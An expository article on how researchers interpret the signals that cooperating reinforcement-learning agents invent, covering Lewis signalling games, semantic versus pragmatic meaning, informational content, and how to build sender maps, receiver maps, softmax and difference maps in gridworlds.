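# Policy maps and the meaning of words that cooperating agents invent

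## Agents that learn to signal, and why their words need interpreting

Emergent communication is signalling that artificial agents develop during training because it helps them earn reward. An agent here is a computer program that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its signals may be arbitrary symbols or lists of numbers, and nobody assigns them meanings beforehand. Suppose two agents learn to find a hidden goal, and one sends symbol 7 shortly before the other turns left. The designers can see that the pair succeeds, but they don't know whether 7 means "left", "the upper room", or nothing.

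One way to compile such a dictionary is to draw maps. When the task takes place in a space, a researcher can mark on a floor plan where the goal was each time the sending agent used a word, or which way the receiving agent tends to move from each spot after receiving that word. These are called policy maps because an agent's rule of behaviour is known as its policy. Reading them requires some knowledge of how the agents learn and why their words could just as easily have had different meanings.

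### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning an agent improves by trial and error. At each time step it receives an observation x, takes an action a and gets a reward, a number that the designers have tied to success at the task. Its policy, written π(a | x), gives the probability of each action from what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards over time with later rewards counting for less:

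R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the sixth move is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, at the start.

Many methods derive a policy from Q-values. Q(x, a) is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation x and follows its policy from then on. In Q-learning, the agent estimates this value for every action. After each step, training moves the estimate for the action taken towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next situation. An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would never discover that one of its low estimates was wrong, so it also needs to explore. Under an ε-greedy rule, it takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and a random action with probability ε. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) set ε to 0.05 in *Learning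 to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, an early study of protocols that neural networks learn for themselves.

A small example shows when signals are useful. An agent starts in the middle of a five-cell corridor. A reward of 1 is at one end or the other with equal chance, but the agent cannot see which. This is partial observation, meaning that what the agent observes leaves out something that matters. Left and right have the same Q-value. If the agent chooses correctly, it reaches the reward on its second move, for a return of 0.9. Otherwise it has to turn round and reaches the reward on its sixth move, for a return of 0.59. The average return is a little under 0.75.

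Now a second agent joins the first. It sees the reward but cannot move, and it can send one of two words. Both agents receive whatever reward the first one earns. The second agent is the sender and the first is the receiver, though in other tasks one agent may play both roles. The receiver's policy becomes π(a | x, m), where m is the message. A code that both agents follow raises the return to 0.9.

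Foerster and colleagues set out the general form of this problem. Several agents share one reward, each privately observes only part of the state of the world, and messages don't directly affect the environment or the reward. Agents have an incentive to communicate only when there is more than one of them and some information is hidden. These same conditions make a code hard to find. A useful word brings no reward unless the receiver already responds to it properly, and without that reward, training makes the sender less likely to use it. Each agent also learns while its partner is changing, so old experience can mislead. Foerster and colleagues therefore turned off experience replay, the usual deep Q-learning practice of training again on stored episodes.

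### Two codes, equally good

The philosopher David Lewis reduced the problem to a simple game in 1969, long before researchers studied it with neural networks. Skyrms (2008) describes the simplest version in *Signals*. One of two states occurs at random. The sender sees the state and sends one of two signals, A or B. The receiver sees only the signal and performs one of two acts. Both players win if the act fits the state, and otherwise both get nothing.

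If the sender uses a different signal for each state, and the receiver a different act for each signal, each has two possible rules:

| | Receiver: A → act 1, B → act 2 | Receiver: A → act 2, B → act 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender: state 1 → A, state 2 → B** | always win | always lose |
| **Sender: state 1 → B, state 2 → A** | always lose | always win |

Lewis's term for a pair of rules that always wins is a signalling system. There are two of them here, and neither has any advantage over the other. The reason is visible in the formula for the expected payoff. In the notation of Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, σ(m | s) is the probability that the sender uses message m in state s, and ρ(a | m) the probability that the receiver answers m with act a. If aₛ is the correct act in state s, both players can expect

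U = Σₛ P(s) Σₘ σ(m | s) ρ(aₛ | m).

Swapping A and B in both σ and ρ only reorders the terms of the inner sum, so U does not change. The same is true for any reshuffling of any number of signals, so a game with ten states, ten signals and ten acts has 10!, or about 3.6 million, perfect codes. An observer can tell which of them a pair of agents has adopted only from how the agents use the signals, because the form of a signal doesn't reveal it.

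The game also has equilibria in which the signals carry no information. If the sender picks A or B by tossing a coin, the receiver can win at most half the time, however it uses the signal. If the receiver ignores the signal, the sender gains nothing by making it informative. Neither agent can improve by changing its strategy alone, so the sender may keep emitting symbols without communicating anything. This is usually called a babbling equilibrium.

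Simple learners nonetheless escape it. *Learning to signal* (Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, 2009) analysed players who choose by drawing balls from urns. The sender has one urn for each state, which starts with one ball marked A and one marked B. The receiver has one urn for each signal, which starts with one ball for each act. Players always put back the ball they drew, and only after a win do they add another like it.

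Suppose that state 2 comes up first, the sender draws A, and the receiver draws act 2. After this win, the sender uses A in state 2 with probability 2/3, and the receiver answers A with act 2 with probability 2/3. In state 1, A now leads to a win one time in three, while B still does so one time in two, so more of the wins there will tend to come from B. Argiento and colleagues proved that the share of wins tends to 1 with probability 1, and that the players end up with each of the two codes with probability 1/2. Two runs of the same program on the same task can therefore give the signals opposite meanings.

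Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) proved in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* that, with more states and signals, the same kind of learning can settle on a code with synonyms (several signals for one state) or bottlenecks (one signal for several states). With three states and three signals, for instance, the sender might use A for both states 1 and 2 and alternate between B and C in state 3. The pair would then win two rounds in three. A researcher studying this code would be wrong to assume that each word stands for a single state, since A covers two, or that different words must differ in meaning, since B and C both stand for state 3.

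### Channels, and two ways to train them

Neural networks can send more than a single A or B. On a discrete channel, a message is one or more words, each a symbol from a fixed vocabulary, and on a continuous channel it is a vector of real numbers. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, point out that a vector passed between two networks works just like another layer inside a single large network, and in effect gives each agent access to the other's internal states. With discrete symbols, each agent has to treat its partner as part of the environment.

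Foerster and colleagues introduced a method for each situation. In Reinforced Inter-Agent Learning (RIAL), the agents learn from reward alone. Each agent estimates separate Q-values for its moves and its words, and uses the ε-greedy rule to choose a move and a word. The sender can judge a word only by the reward that follows, which may come much later and may depend more on the receiver's luck than on the word.

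Differentiable Inter-Agent Learning (DIAL) gives the sender more informative feedback than RIAL, which only evaluates the one word the sender chose. During training, the output of the sender's network goes straight into the receiver's network as a real number. The training procedure can then compute a gradient, which is the rate at which the receiver's error would change if the message were slightly different, and pass it back through the channel to adjust the sender. The gradient shows in which direction to change the message. During training, DIAL also adds noise to the number and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. After training, the message is a single bit, which is 1 if the raw number is above zero and 0 otherwise.

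A year later, OpenAI's *Learning to communicate* (2017) described agents that trained with continuous approximations of words and ended with discrete ones. To the agents, each word was just a position in a list. The researchers added glosses, which are human phrases such as "go to" and "look at". These glosses depended on details of the set-up. When the agents shared one set of coordinates, they developed words for the "top-most" or "left-most" landmark. When each agent had its own point of view, they referred to landmarks by colour instead. With a large vocabulary, a single word could mean a whole sentence, such as an order to the red agent to go to the blue landmark, so the agents' words need not correspond to words in a human language.

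### Picking an item, or walking a route

Much of the research on emergent communication uses referential games, which are closely related to Lewis's game. In Lazaridou and Baroni's main example, the sender is shown two photographs from two of about 500 categories, such as a dog and a car, and is told which is the target. It sends one symbol, and the receiver picks a photograph. Agents learn to do this well, which shows that they share a code but not that their symbols name things like dogs and cars. In a later experiment, researchers trained agents on the same photographs, then tested them on blobs of random visual noise. The agents communicated nearly as well as before, so they were probably using the symbols to compare shallow properties of the two images.

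In a referential game, the receiver responds to a message by choosing one item from a set of candidates. Analysts therefore tend to match the sender's messages to the properties of the items they describe. In *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026) automated this matching for images of simple shapes. Their algorithm groups messages by a property of the image, such as the shape on one side, and looks for positions where every message in the group has the same symbol.

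Navigation tasks provide more behaviour to examine than one-shot games, because a word can affect every move the receiver makes on its way to the goal. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication*, distinguish one-shot games from environments in which agents act over many steps in a structured space, often a gridworld, which is a floor plan divided into square cells. In the corridor example, if the word is held at A, the receiver has a preferred direction in each cell, and an arrow in every cell records its whole response to A. The same procedure in two dimensions gives a floor plan full of arrows. Kajić, Aygün and Precup (2020), in *Learning to cooperate*, examined gridworld policies in a similar way and interpreted words as meaning, for example, "left" or "upper left room".

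Tasks with many steps also make it harder to tell whether the messages matter. In a referential game, the receiver cannot beat chance without the message, so a receiver that scores well must be using it. In a maze, the receiver can often find the goal by searching, as the one in the corridor does with four extra moves. Agents can therefore earn high reward even if the receiver ignores the messages, so researchers have to test separately whether messages depend on what the sender observes (positive signalling) and whether they change what the receiver does (positive listening).

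### Who needs to read the messages

What the agents' words mean matters when something goes wrong. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) describes emergent protocols as often brittle and hard to debug or trust because people cannot interpret them. When a team of robots fails, an engineer needs to know whether the sender reported the wrong thing or the receiver mishandled a correct report, because the two faults call for different repairs.

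Interpreting agents' signals matters more when people have to supervise the agents. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) considers an electricity grid in which learning agents balance supply and demand using a protocol they develop themselves. Operators who cannot read the signals have trouble diagnosing errors or spotting malicious behaviour. The protocol also keeps changing as the agents learn, so security software has no stable baseline of normal traffic for detecting intrusions. The scenario is hypothetical and no grid has failed this way, but the mechanism requires only that agents keep learning after deployment.

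Agents that have trained together often cannot understand agents from another training run, as the two codes of Lewis's game suggest. A person who wants to cooperate with them faces the same problem. Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoided it by training agents to produce and interpret descriptions in a language that humans had defined. These agents outperformed ones with emergent codes on various tasks, and worked better with new partners and with people.

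That result is a fair argument for avoiding invented words where possible. Agents built on large language models can write to each other in English, and *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026), a design for factory control, lists as a practical benefit that a human supervisor can read these messages without decoding them. But some language-model agents pass each other internal vectors instead of text. *Beyond tokens* (2026) surveys such systems and likens them to the learned channels of 2016. Their supervisors again have to work out what lists of numbers stand for from what the agents do.

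## Two senses of meaning: what a word reports and what it brings about

Evidence about an invented word comes from when the sender uses it and what the receiver does next. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) considered a definition of meaning based on each. They wanted to translate the vectors that trained agents exchange into short English phrases, so they had to decide what a translation should preserve.

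The sender, player a, observes x_a and sends a message z. The receiver, player b, observes x_b and takes an action u_b. On the semantic view, the meaning of z is the distribution p(x_a | z, x_b), which gives the probability of each situation the sender might be in, given the message and what the receiver can see. On the pragmatic view, the meaning is p(u_b | z, x_b), the probability of each action the receiver might take, given the same information. Suppose a sender uses symbol 7 only when the goal is in the upper room, and a receiver in the hall responds by turning left. The semantic meaning of 7 is "the goal is in the upper room", and its pragmatic meaning, at least for a receiver in the hall, is "turn left".

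### Working back from the sender's policy

The pragmatic meaning of a message is the receiver's policy with that message filled in, so it needs no derivation. The semantic meaning is the probability of a situation given a message, so an analyst has to work backwards from the sender's policy, p(z | x_a), which gives the probability of a message given a situation.

Bayes' rule converts one into the other. The sender chooses z from its own observation alone, so the probability that x_a, x_b and z all occur together is p(z | x_a) p(x_a, x_b). Dividing by the total probability of z and x_b gives

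p(x_a | z, x_b) = p(z | x_a) p(x_a, x_b) / Σ p(z | x′) p(x′, x_b),

where the sum runs over every situation x′ that the sender might be in.

A building has four rooms, and the goal is equally likely to be in each. The sender always uses word K when the goal is in room 1, uses it half the time when the goal is in room 2, and never uses it for rooms 3 and 4. The four products in the formula are in the ratio 1 : ½ : 0 : 0, so K means room 1 with probability 2/3 and room 2 with probability 1/3. If the receiver is in room 2 and sees that the goal isn't there, K means room 1 for certain.

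The answer also depends on how common each situation is. If the goal is in room 2 four times as often as in room 1, then when the sender sends K, the goal is in room 2 with probability 2/3, even though the sender's policy hasn't changed.

The receiver's policy does not appear in the formula. Andreas and colleagues describe the distribution as the belief that a message induces in a listener, but they mean an ideal listener that knows the sender's policy and performs one step of Bayesian inference. They accept that people and trained agents do not generally compute such distributions explicitly, though earlier work had successfully modelled both as Bayesian reasoners. The semantic meaning therefore depends on the sender and its environment, and would be the same if the receiver ignored every message, whereas the pragmatic meaning depends on the receiver. This difference is easy to overlook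 in their set-up because they assume that both players share one policy. Two agents with separate networks can differ in how they use a word and how they respond to it.

### Translating "hexagon"

The two definitions sometimes call for different translations of the same word. In an example from Andreas and colleagues, player a is secretly assigned one of three shapes, and player b has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match its size. One language, printed in blue, has a name for every shape. The other, printed in red, has only the words "few" and "many", for the number of sides. A large triangle, a large hexagon and a small octagon would fit their description:

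| Shape | Correct lever | Blue word | Red word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | large | triangle | few |
| Hexagon | large | hexagon | many |
| Octagon | small | octagon | many |

Two blue speakers can win every time. A red listener who hears "few" knows the shape is the triangle and pulls "large". After "many", the shape could be the hexagon or the octagon. If the shapes are equally common, either lever is then right half the time, so red speakers win at most two rounds in three.

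Suppose that a blue speaker says "hexagon" to a red listener, and a translator has to choose a red word. The blue word gives the hexagon a probability of 1, "many" gives it ½ and "few" gives it 0, so under the semantic view the translator picks "many". Under the pragmatic view, the translator compares what listeners do. A blue listener who hears "hexagon" always pulls the "large" lever, and "few" is the only red word that guarantees the same response, so the translator picks "few". The red listener then pulls the correct lever but believes that the shape is a triangle.

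Andreas and colleagues chose the semantic view because they wanted translations to give people true beliefs about the agents, and they proved a limit on how much this choice can reduce reward. Their reason applies to anyone who reads messages to find faults. An engineer who saw "few" in a log of pragmatic translations would conclude that the sender had mistaken a hexagon for a triangle when it had not.

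### Reports and orders

Philosophers had already drawn a similar distinction for Lewis's signalling game. Franke restates Lewis's definitions in *An adaptationist criterion for signal meaning*. The indicative meaning of a signal is the set of states in which the sender uses it, and its imperative meaning is the set of acts it triggers. These are close to the semantic and pragmatic meanings with the probabilities left out. In a signalling system, each signal goes with one state and one act, so signal A could equally well mean "this is state 1" or "do act 1".

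Lewis thought that circumstances could sometimes favour one reading. According to *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* (Huttegger, 2007), his test was which player has to deliberate. If the sender passes on what it sees and the receiver has to work out what to do, the signal is a report. If the sender works out what to do and the receiver simply does it, the signal is an order. When both descriptions fit, the signal is neutral. A doctor who prescribes a treatment without explaining the illness is giving an order, since the patient lacks the knowledge to make the decision.

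Millikan (1995) argues in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that the simplest signals are reports and orders at once. Millikan starts from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the bag when the list is a shopping list and in the list when it is an inventory. Millikan calls the shopping list directive and the inventory descriptive.

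A hen's food call is both directive and descriptive. It is directive ("come here and eat") because its function is to bring the chicks to the food, and descriptive ("there is food here") because it can do this properly only if there is food. A honeybee's dance likewise shows other bees both where the nectar is and where to fly.

Millikan argues that such signals are more primitive than a report joined to an order. An animal can use a pure report only by combining it with a goal, and a pure order only by combining it with facts, so both require some capacity for inference. The chicks don't need to infer anything, because the call leads directly to movement. Many receivers in emergent communication look more like the chicks than like a person reading an inventory. The network takes a message and an observation and outputs a Q-value for each action. It may form something like a belief about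 the goal in the process, but its training does not require one.

Other philosophers dispute how widely this idea applies. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that combining it with the core of theories like Millikan's implies that every representation is both descriptive and directive, which would undermine one of the main reasons for proposing the category. Ward (2026) sets a stricter condition, under which a directive representation must help a system reach a particular outcome under varying conditions, without being tied to any one behaviour. A word that makes a receiver step left from every cell would probably fail this test. It would be more likely to pass if it made the receiver step left from one cell and up from another, so that the receiver always ended in the same room.

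### Content measured in bits

Skyrms replaced the question of what a signal means with the question of how much it changes probabilities. The informational content of a signal M about the states S₁, S₂ and so on is a list, or vector, with one entry for each state:

⟨log₂ P(S₁ | M)/P(S₁), log₂ P(S₂ | M)/P(S₂), …⟩

An entry is positive if the signal makes the state more likely, zero if it makes no difference, and minus infinity if it rules the state out. Suppose the four rooms are equally likely and the sender uses a word only for room 2. The word raises the probability of room 2 from ¼ to 1, so the entry for that room is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The probability of every other room falls to 0, so the vector is ⟨−∞, 2, −∞, −∞⟩.

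For word K, whose probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, the vector is about ⟨1.42, 0.42, −∞, −∞⟩. The quantity of information is the average of the entries, weighted by the probabilities after the signal. It is 2 bits for the word used only for room 2 and about 1.08 bits for K. A word used only for room 3 would also carry 2 bits, but its content would be different because the 2 would be in another position.

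The same calculation works for acts. If a receiver opens each of four doors equally often overall, but always opens door 2 after a certain word, that word's content about acts is also ⟨−∞, 2, −∞, −∞⟩. The receiver's policy determines the probability of an act after the word, but the act's overall probability also depends on how often the sender uses each word. So unlike the pragmatic meaning, this vector depends on the sender as well as the receiver.

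Exploration removes the infinities. Suppose there are four words, one for each room, and the sender follows an ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.05. When it uses the word for room 2, the probability that the goal is there is 0.9625, and the probability for each of the other rooms is 0.0125. The vector becomes about ⟨−4.32, 1.94, −4.32, −4.32⟩. If a word means the set of states it does not rule out, this word now means "some room or other", as Franke notes of any signalling system with uniform errors, but the vector still clearly shows that the goal is most likely in room 2.

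A related problem is explaining how a report can be false. If a word's content includes every state in which the sender ever uses it, the sender can never use it falsely. As Franke explains, Skyrms counts a signal as misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of another. By this definition, the exploring sender misinforms whenever it uses the word for room 2 while the goal is in room 3, because the probability of room 3 falls from 0.25 to 0.0125. Birch (2014), in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, suggests taking the content from the nearest equilibrium in which different states get different signals. The random uses would then count as errors rather than as part of the meaning.

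Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, leave out the logarithms and list only the probabilities after the signal, so the word for room 2 has the content ⟨0, 1, 0, 0⟩. This is what Andreas and colleagues call semantic meaning, when the receiver sees nothing relevant itself. Unlike Skyrms's vector, the list can look like content even when the sender chooses words at random, because it then shows only how common each state is. Shea and colleagues therefore stipulate that a signal that changes no probabilities has no content.

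They also define functional content, which depends on both agents and exists only at an equilibrium that selection or learning maintains. It includes only the states in which using the signal brings both agents more than they could get without signals, because those states help sustain the practice. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be in any of four rooms, and the sender has only three words. The sender uses A for rooms 1 and 2, B for room 3 and C for room 4. The receiver always goes to room 1 after A, and to the correct room after B or C. Without signals the pair would win one round in four, so A brings a gain when the goal is in room 1 and none when it is in room 2. The informational content of A is divided equally between the two rooms, but its functional content is room 1 alone.

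### When the two senses come apart

Agents can fail to coordinate every time without losing any information. Skyrms considers a sender with a different signal for each state and a receiver that responds to each signal with a different act, always the wrong one. The signals carry as much information as possible about both states and acts. Shea and colleagues point out that the signals' content about states would be the same if the receiver always chose the best act. A researcher who studied only the sender would therefore see a perfect code and miss the team's failure.

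In a team that always wins Lewis's simplest game, states and acts match one to one, so the agents' behaviour doesn't show whether a signal is a report or an order. Franke (2012), in *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning*, says these signals seem to be hybrids of assertions and directives. Philosophers have had to add something to the game to tell the two apart.

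Huttegger added a choice about whether to deliberate. In state 1 the sender has to deliberate and the receiver has to act at once, and in state 2 the roles are reversed. When players won only if they got both the act and the roles right, every simulated population settled on a code with one order and one report. About 80% of populations still did so when players got half the payoff for choosing the right act but the wrong roles. In the others, the same player always deliberated, which by Lewis's test makes both signals reports or both orders.

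Huttegger suggests that some animals use both kinds. California ground squirrels have one alarm call mainly for birds of prey and another mainly for predators on the ground. But they sometimes give the "bird" call for a ground predator that is already close, and the "ground" call for a bird that is still far away. So the "bird" call may mean something closer to "hide now", and the "ground" call something closer to "something is approaching". A researcher who defined each call by its most frequent cause would miss this.

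Chen (2025), in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, reports an objection by Kevin Zollman. In Huttegger's best codes, every signal still identifies both the state and the act perfectly, whereas an assertion should carry perfect information only about the state and a directive only about the act. Zollman therefore designed a game with one sender and two receivers that have to do different things. In state 1, receiver 1 should do act 1 and receiver 2 should do act 2. In state 2 they should swap. The sender can send each receiver a different signal, and the three can succeed in two ways:

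| | Code made of reports | Code made of orders |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1** | A to both receivers | A to receiver 1, B to receiver 2 |
| **State 2** | B to both receivers | B to receiver 1, A to receiver 2 |
| **Response to A** | receiver 1 does act 1, receiver 2 does act 2 | both do act 1 |
| **Response to B** | receiver 1 does act 2, receiver 2 does act 1 | both do act 2 |
| **Content of A about states** | ⟨1, −∞⟩ | ⟨0, 0⟩ |
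| **Content of A about acts** | ⟨0, 0⟩ | ⟨1, −∞⟩ |

The last two rows apply Skyrms's formula to both receivers together, with the two states equally likely. A identifies the state but not the act in the code made of reports, and the act but not the state in the code made of orders. A researcher who records only receiver 1 can't distinguish the codes, because in both, that receiver gets A and does act 1 in state 1, and gets B and does act 2 in state 2.

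Neither of Zollman's codes contains both reports and orders. Chen designed a game that allows both, with two-part messages and a receiver that makes its own observation. In half the states the message alone determines the right act, and in the other half the receiver also needs its observation. One part of the message can show which case applies, and so mark the rest as an order or a report. About a third of the simulated learners that reached perfect play had a code with such a marker. Chen concedes that the marker might itself just report one more fact about the state.

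These accounts can disagree about the glosses given to maze agents' words, such as Kajić, Aygün and Precup's "left" and "upper left room". By Chen's standard, "left" is an order because it determines the move, and "upper left room" is a report because the receiver must also consider its own position. By Ward's standard, "left" may be only a trigger, while the word for the room could be a directive, "go to the upper left room". The receiver moves in the same way on either reading. A second receiver with a different job could help decide between these readings, as in Zollman's game. If the sender used the same word to a receiver that had to keep out of the upper left room, and that receiver kept out, the word could not be an order to go there.

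## How sender maps and receiver maps are made

In a gridworld, a researcher who can run the trained networks can test them directly instead of waiting for a word to come up in play. *Learning to cooperate* examined which word the sender chooses when the goal is at location (x, y), and where the receiver goes if it gets message m at location (x, y). A sender map plots the sender's choices on the grid and is evidence of what a word reports, while a receiver map plots the receiver's moves and is evidence of what a word makes the receiver do.

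Both kinds of map can be made for a small corridor with cells numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The receiver starts in cell 3, and the goal is equally likely to be in any of the other four cells. The sender uses word A when the goal is in cell 1 or 2 and word B when it is in cell 4 or 5, so the two words are equally frequent. The receiver sees only its own cell and the word, which stays the same until the round ends. At cell 3, the receiver goes left with probability 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B, and otherwise goes right.

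### The sender map

1. Put the goal in one cell and give the sender's network the input it would get in the game.
2. Turn off exploration and record the most probable word, or the one with the highest Q-value.
3. Repeat this for every cell where the goal can be.
4. Give each word a colour and colour the cells of the plan accordingly.

In the corridor, cells 1 and 2 get one colour and cells 4 and 5 another. Cell 3 stays blank because the goal is never where the receiver starts. *Learning to cooperate* left the centre of its 5 × 5 plans blank for the same reason, so a map of its empty room takes only 24 runs of the sender's network.

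This simple procedure works only if the sender sees nothing but the goal. In *From Grunts to Grammar*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of agents to collect items together in a gridworld. Each agent sees a 3 × 3 patch around itself, knows its own position, receives its partner's last word and has a memory. Any of these may affect the word it sends, so the agent has no single sender map. The researcher has to hold the other inputs fixed and make one map for each setting, or average over the settings that occur in play.

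Recording only the most probable word also loses information. If a sender uses one word 51% of the time for some goal and another word 49%, the map gives that cell to the more frequent word. One can instead draw a separate map for each word and shade each cell by the probability that the sender uses that word for a goal there. Bayes' rule then converts these probabilities into the probability of each goal given the word.

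Records of actual play give that second set of probabilities directly. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) introduces a game with treasure at the bottom of one of four tunnels. One agent, the finder, can find the treasure but not reach it. The other, the collector, can reach it but would have to search for it. The finder sends one of five symbols at every step. After training, Eccles and colleagues ran 100 episodes and tabulated how often the treasure was in each tunnel when the finder sent each symbol. In the run with the median reward, the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel 75% of the time when the finder sent symbol 2. Symbol 4 gave the collector almost no information, since the chance for each tunnel was between 20% and 28%. A table like this reflects everything the sender saw or remembered, but it contains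 few examples of rare situations, whereas placing the goal by hand covers rare and common locations equally well.

### The receiver map

1. Choose a word and hold it fixed.
2. Place the receiver in one cell, give its network that cell and the word, and record the probability or Q-value of every action.
3. Draw an arrow in the cell for the best action.
4. Repeat this for every cell, then start a new plan for the next word.

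With four words and 25 cells, this takes 100 runs of the receiver's network. If the corridor's receiver prefers the same direction in the other cells as it does in cell 3, the maps are:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sender map** (word for a goal in this cell) | A | A | start | B | B |
| **Receiver map for A** (move from this cell) | – | ← | ← | ← | ← |
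| **Receiver map for B** (move from this cell) | → | → | → | → | – |

Each cell in the sender map is a place where the goal might be, and each cell in a receiver map is a place where the receiver might be standing. So the B in cell 4 of the sender map doesn't conflict with the left-pointing arrow in cell 4 of the receiver map for A. The dashes mark cells where the receiver never has to choose an action. After A, for example, it has always found the goal by the time it reaches cell 1. The network would still output an action for that cell, but training has never corrected that output.

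The researcher follows the arrows from the start to find the receiver's route. After A, the receiver goes from cell 3 to cell 2 and then to cell 1, passing both goals that A covers. The researcher can stop at the first cell that the route visits twice, because a receiver without memory would repeat the same loop for ever.

If the sender can change its word at every step, the route switches from one map to another. *Mastering emergent language* (2019) exploited this. The researchers worked out which of a learning agent's moves went with which messages from its guide, then took over the guide's channel and sent a sequence of messages that should have produced a waltz. The learner performed the waltz, but a larger test with 500 messages showed that it did not follow them blindly.

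An arrow in each cell describes the whole policy only if the receiver's choice depends only on its location and the word. The receivers in *Learning to cooperate* met this condition. *Bidirectional Emergent Language in Situated Environments* (Wolff, Mayer and colleagues, 2024) also trained agents without memory, partly because this made it easier to analyse how messages affect actions.

The treasure collector that Eccles and colleagues trained has a memory, and they tabulated its actions by symbol but not by location. After symbol 2 it moved up 48% of the time, right 32% and left only 3%. This fits a collector that must climb out of the wrong tunnel before it can move towards the rightmost one. But the table would look the same if the collector moved sometimes up and sometimes right at every location, and we could only distinguish these cases with a map.

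A researcher who can't run the networks may still have a log of messages and moves. *Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (Cope and McBurney, 2025) shows how to work out the goals from such a log, assuming that the receiver always takes a shortest route. For example, suppose the receiver gets the message 0011 on a 4 × 4 grid and then moves right, right and up. It must have started in one of the two left-hand columns and below the top row, so the goal must be in one of the two right-hand columns and above the bottom row, which leaves six of the 16 cells. The researcher repeats this for every other use of 0011 and keeps only the goals that fit them all. However, a single move off a shortest route can eliminate the true goal, and the method is unsuitable for a word like A that covers several goals.

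### What an arrow leaves out

A best-action arrow looks the same whether the receiver chooses that action 51% or 99% of the time. This problem is worse on open floors, where two routes to the goal are often equally short and a tiny difference between two Q-values decides which way the arrow points.

The usual remedy is to draw the arrow as a sum of the four directions, each weighted by its probability:

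v(x, m) = Σₐ π(a | x, m) eₐ

Here eₐ is an arrow of length 1 in the direction of action a. The horizontal part of the sum is the probability of right minus the probability of left, and the vertical part is the probability of up minus the probability of down. At cell 3 after A, the horizontal part is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the arrow points left with length 0.8. *Policy Trajectory Visualization*, a short post about a maze-solving network, drew arrows this way and redrew them during training. The network learned to avoid different walls at different times, which a map of the finished policy could not have shown.

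Opposite preferences cancel in the sum, so very different policies can produce the same arrow, or none:

| Action probabilities | Arrow | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Left 0.5, right 0.5 | none | 1 bit |
| Each of the four directions 0.25 | none | 2 bits |
| Stay put 1 | none | 0 bits |
| Up 0.5, right 0.5 | diagonal, 0.71 long | 1 bit |

The diagonal arrow is also misleading, since the receiver can't move diagonally and the arrow may point into a wall. A second map helps with these cases by showing entropy, −Σₐ π(a | x, m) log₂ π(a | x, m), which measures how unpredictable the action is. It distinguishes a receiver that stays put from one that goes left or right equally often. *Effective Communication with Dynamic Feature Compression* (2024) studies an observer that sends compressed messages to a robot. It divides the space of possible states into cells, plots both policies in each cell, and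 plots the entropy of the robot's actions separately.

Probabilities also show how far to trust a route. If the receiver takes the best action with probability 0.6 at each of ten steps, it completes the whole route only about 0.6% of the time. This makes long routes hard to compare with short ones. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, therefore used the geometric mean of the probabilities along a path:

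(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

This value is 0.6 for the ten-step route, and it would still be 0.6 for a route of three or thirty steps. Mini and colleagues coloured each square of a maze by the value for the path from the start to that square. The value measures how strongly the policy favours the path at a typical step, not how likely the agent is to reach the square.

### From Q-values to preferences

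Some receivers output probabilities, and others output only Q-values. The standard way to turn Q-values into probabilities is the Boltzmann or softmax formula. Following the form in *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning* (2025), with the message added, it is

P(a | x, m) = e^(βQ(x, m, a)) / Σ e^(βQ(x, m, a′)),

where the sum runs over every available action a′. When β = 0, all actions are equally probable. As β grows, the best action takes nearly all the probability.

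Suppose a Q-learner in the corridor has estimated its returns perfectly, with a discount factor of 0.9. After A, going left from cell 3 reaches the goal in one or two moves, for an average return of 0.95. Going right first takes two extra moves and lowers the return to 0.77. The formula gives left a probability of about 0.55 if β = 1, 0.90 if β = 12 and almost exactly 1 if β = 50. So the length of the arrow depends on the researcher's choice of β as well as on the receiver. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that there is no straightforward way to set this parameter. It uses a temperature instead of β, and a low temperature corresponds to a high β. At a minimum, maps being compared need the same β.

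Even with β fixed, a short arrow need not mean that the receiver is less likely to choose the correct action. In cell 5 after A, left is still clearly correct, with a return of 0.77. Going right hits the wall, which wastes only one move, so its return is 0.69. This gap is smaller than in cell 3, so with β = 12 the softmax probability of left falls to 0.72. But an ε-greedy receiver with ε = 0.05 would go left 97.5% of the time from either cell. The softmax map shows how much better the receiver estimates one action to be than another, and it describes behaviour only if the receiver chooses its actions by the softmax formula.

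### Subtracting a baseline

A long arrow may have nothing to do with the word. In a dead end, a sensible receiver turns back after any message, so the same long arrow appears on every map. A difference map removes such habits by subtracting a baseline policy:

D(a | x, m) = π(a | x, m) − π(a | x, baseline)

A positive value means the word makes the action more likely than under the baseline. The values in each cell add up to zero, because any probability one action gains must come from the others. In the dead end, the values are all close to zero.

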